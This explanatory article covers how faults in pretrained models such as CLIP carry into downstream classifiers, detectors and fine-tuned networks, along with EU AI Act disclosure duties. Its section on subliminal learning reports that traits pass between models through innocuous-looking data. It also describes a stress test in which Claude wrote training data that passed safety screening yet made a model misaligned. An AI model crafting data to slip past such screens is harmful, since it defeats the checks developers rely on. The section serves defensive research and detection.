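With the logos, 55.1% of the CLIP classifier's errors were "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other classifiers. Yet CLIP was more accurate than SimCLR and about level with Barlow Twins. A developer who rejected CLIP because of this fault could have ended up with a worse classifier.

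SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different fault. They treated photographs of fish as similar because of the people holding the fish. The researchers selected photographs with people and rebalanced them so that a person's presence no longer hinted at the species. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins and from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR. The result for SimCLR is less convincing, because its accuracy was just as low on photographs without people (78.4%).

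In the last example, a simple detector for factory inspection flags a product if its photograph differs too much from photographs of products without defects. Suppose the threshold is 4, a scratch adds 3 to the difference, and harmless fine detail, such as wood grain, adds 2. The total of 5 triggers an alarm. If smoother image resizing reduces what the fine detail adds to 0.5, the total falls to 3.5 and the detector misses the scratch.

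Similarly, when Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a resizing method that smooths images in the experiment, which covered five kinds of product, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26% and F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Attributions that divided the score between coarse and fine detail had pointed to this weakness. Blurring all images before they reached the detector, in both training and use, raised the F1 measured after the switch to 0.93. This detector does not use a pretrained network, so the fault passes from its difference score to the alarm threshold built on it. PatchCore is a more advanced detector that does use one. Its F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.85 after the switch and reached 0.96 with blurring.

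### Faults that survive fine-tuning

Kauffmann and colleagues kept their representation models frozen. Fine-tuning can change an inherited pattern, but *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) explains why it may not. In a linear classifier, each training example changes a weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Suppose a classifier computes a × shadow + b × tag and starts with b = 3. If the new hospital never prints tags, the tag input is always 0, so b stays at 3 throughout training. If a tag appears later, the classifier will react to it as strongly as before.

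To test this in image networks, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs used for pretraining. The training images for the new tasks had no squares, but adding one to a test image still caused errors. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced this effect but did not remove it. They then added squares to the new training images at random, so that the squares were unrelated to the labels. This removed the effect when they fine-tuned the whole network, but did not fully remove it when they retrained only the last layer.

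Fine-tuned networks also inherited a fault that nobody had planted. Networks pretrained on ImageNet associate a round yellow shape with tennis balls. After fine-tuning on a dataset without tennis balls, they still reacted to such a shape, while networks trained from scratch did not.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned models can inherit bias from pretrained models. Fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct this bias, often with a negligible effect on performance.

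Social bias may be harder to trace. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) measured bias in 29 CLIP models and in captioning and visual question-answering systems built on them. In 28 comparisons, they found no consistent relation between a CLIP model's bias and that of the system built on it. They suggest that training for the new task makes the representations of different CLIP models more alike. Their results are compatible with those of Salman and colleagues, who followed one feature at a time, because a particular fault can persist even if the pretrained model's overall bias score doesn't predict the final system's score. The overall score also hides differences between kinds of image. For example, the CLIP model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on photographs with guitars.

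Finding the same pattern before and after fine-tuning doesn't show that the new model uses it. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found that one of a model's 144 attention heads, which direct information between parts of an image, focused on corner text in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the head still did so in 121 of the 123. But in a classifier already adapted to X-rays, switching off the head changed the diagnosis for 4.9% of the affected X-rays and 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads as well didn't produce a clearer difference between the two groups.

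Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, so the fault does not show in the outputs. It is also possible that the text hardly affects the diagnosis. A more direct test would be to erase the text from the films and check whether the diagnosis changes, because this removes the information from every part of the network at once.

### Where to make the repair

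Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP itself by removing the early-layer feature maps that responded most to text. A feature map is the grid of activations that one learned filter produces.

| Feature maps removed | Accuracy without added logos | Accuracy with added logos |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

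Removing five maps almost eliminated the effect of the logos without lowering accuracy, but removing 20 lowered accuracy on all photographs. The researchers argue for repairing the pretrained model itself, so that developers who build on it don't each have to find and correct the fault, and those who never look for it are also protected.

The main difficulty is that a feature that is a fault in one task can be useful in another. Someone who uses CLIP to sort photographs of shop signs needs it to respond to text. Kauffmann and colleagues tested the repaired CLIP only on trucks, not on the COVID-19 detector or on tasks that require reading, so it is still a hypothesis that the repair benefits all users. Downstream developers know which features are legitimate for their task, and the results of Salman and colleagues suggest that these developers can often correct a known fault by fine-tuning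 the whole network on suitable data.

Repairing the pretrained model therefore makes sense when hardly anyone needs the feature, as with noise from image resizing. For text, the provider could offer both the original and a repaired version, and publish a test for the fault. Downstream developers would then know what to look for, which is usually the hardest part of correcting a model.

### Traits that pass through training data

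A model can also influence another model by generating its training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and others reported that a language model could pass on a trait, such as a fondness for an animal, through seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A second model trained on the lists acquired the trait, even after the researchers had filtered out any reference to it. They called this subliminal learning.

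van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect. In one case, the share of answers in which a model named a particular politician rose from about 0.06% to 78%. A simple classifier could hardly distinguish a set of number lists that carried a trait from ordinary ones (AUROC 0.53). But the effect varied widely, and one of the three models they tested acquired almost nothing.

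Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model instead of all its parameters. In their experiments, the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning and usually weakened or vanished when the instructions given to the model differed from those used in training. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it in a small model with full fine-tuning.

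Tang and colleagues also found that traits could pass between different models, though much less reliably. When both models were the same, 97% of training runs produced a stronger preference than any control run. With different architectures, only 14% did, and the typical increase in those runs was 2.5 percentage points instead of 35.3. Developers could therefore reduce the risk, though not eliminate it, by generating training data with a model unrelated to the one being trained.

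In October 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. In this stress test, Claude wrote the data for a small research model and could practise getting past the screen. The result shows what a determined attacker might achieve, but not how often ordinary data have this effect.

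Both lines of work imply that screening the data is not enough, and that developers should also test the trained model, including on subjects unrelated to the data. Developers can also examine the model's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from how fine-tuning changed a model's weights, without access to the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that traits passed through the data in all eight new tasks it tried, and presents a method that detects and prevents this without harming task performance.

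### What a reuser can inspect

How thoroughly a developer can check someone else's model depends on the access they have.

| Access | What the developer can examine | What the developer can't examine |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Attributions, activations, changes made by fine-tuning, and the effect of removing parts | Training data, unless the provider publishes them |
| Interface only | Outputs for any inputs the interface accepts | Weights and, usually, activations |
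| Documents only | The provider's account of the data, tests and known faults | Whether that account is correct and complete |

A developer who suspects a specific fault can test for it through an interface, without the model's weights. Salman and colleagues' check for the tennis-ball fault needs only the model's outputs. If the interface returns representations, a developer can also edit one of two images and see how their similarity changes. For the two X-rays with a shadow and a tag, erasing one tag lowers the similarity from 5 to 2, while erasing one shadow lowers it only to 4. A developer who has never thought about tags is less likely to try erasing one, and BiLRP, which could reveal their influence, needs the weights.

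Providers can also change or withdraw an interface. Van der Weijden and colleagues could not repeat the original experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, because the fine-tuning interface was no longer available. Nief and colleagues note that outsiders can't check whether the team's LoRA-based explanation applies to those results, because OpenAI does not describe its fine-tuning procedure in detail.

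Developers can still use a model's documentation to decide what to test. A developer who reads that CLIP learned from images and captions might guess that it responds to text in images. A list of the models that generated any training data would help developers check for inherited traits, because those traits may not be detectable in the data.

### What EU law requires providers to disclose

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give downstream developers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum information, including the intended tasks, the architecture, the number of parameters, and the type and origin of the training data. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Open-source models whose weights,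 architecture and usage information are public are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk.

Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. If the COVID-19 detector were a high-risk product, a provider who knew about its false positives on films from other sources would have to disclose them, but one who had tested only its overall accuracy might not know about them.

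The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law.

CLIP probably falls outside Article 53. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally reserve the term "general-purpose" for models that are trained with large amounts of computing power and generate text, speech, images or video, but CLIP produces only representations. Article 25 requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to provide necessary information under a written agreement, but it exempts open-source components that are not general-purpose models. A company that builds a medical product on CLIP may therefore have no legal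 right to information about the model from OpenAI, which released it. But CLIP's weights are public, so the company could inspect the model as Kauffmann and colleagues did.
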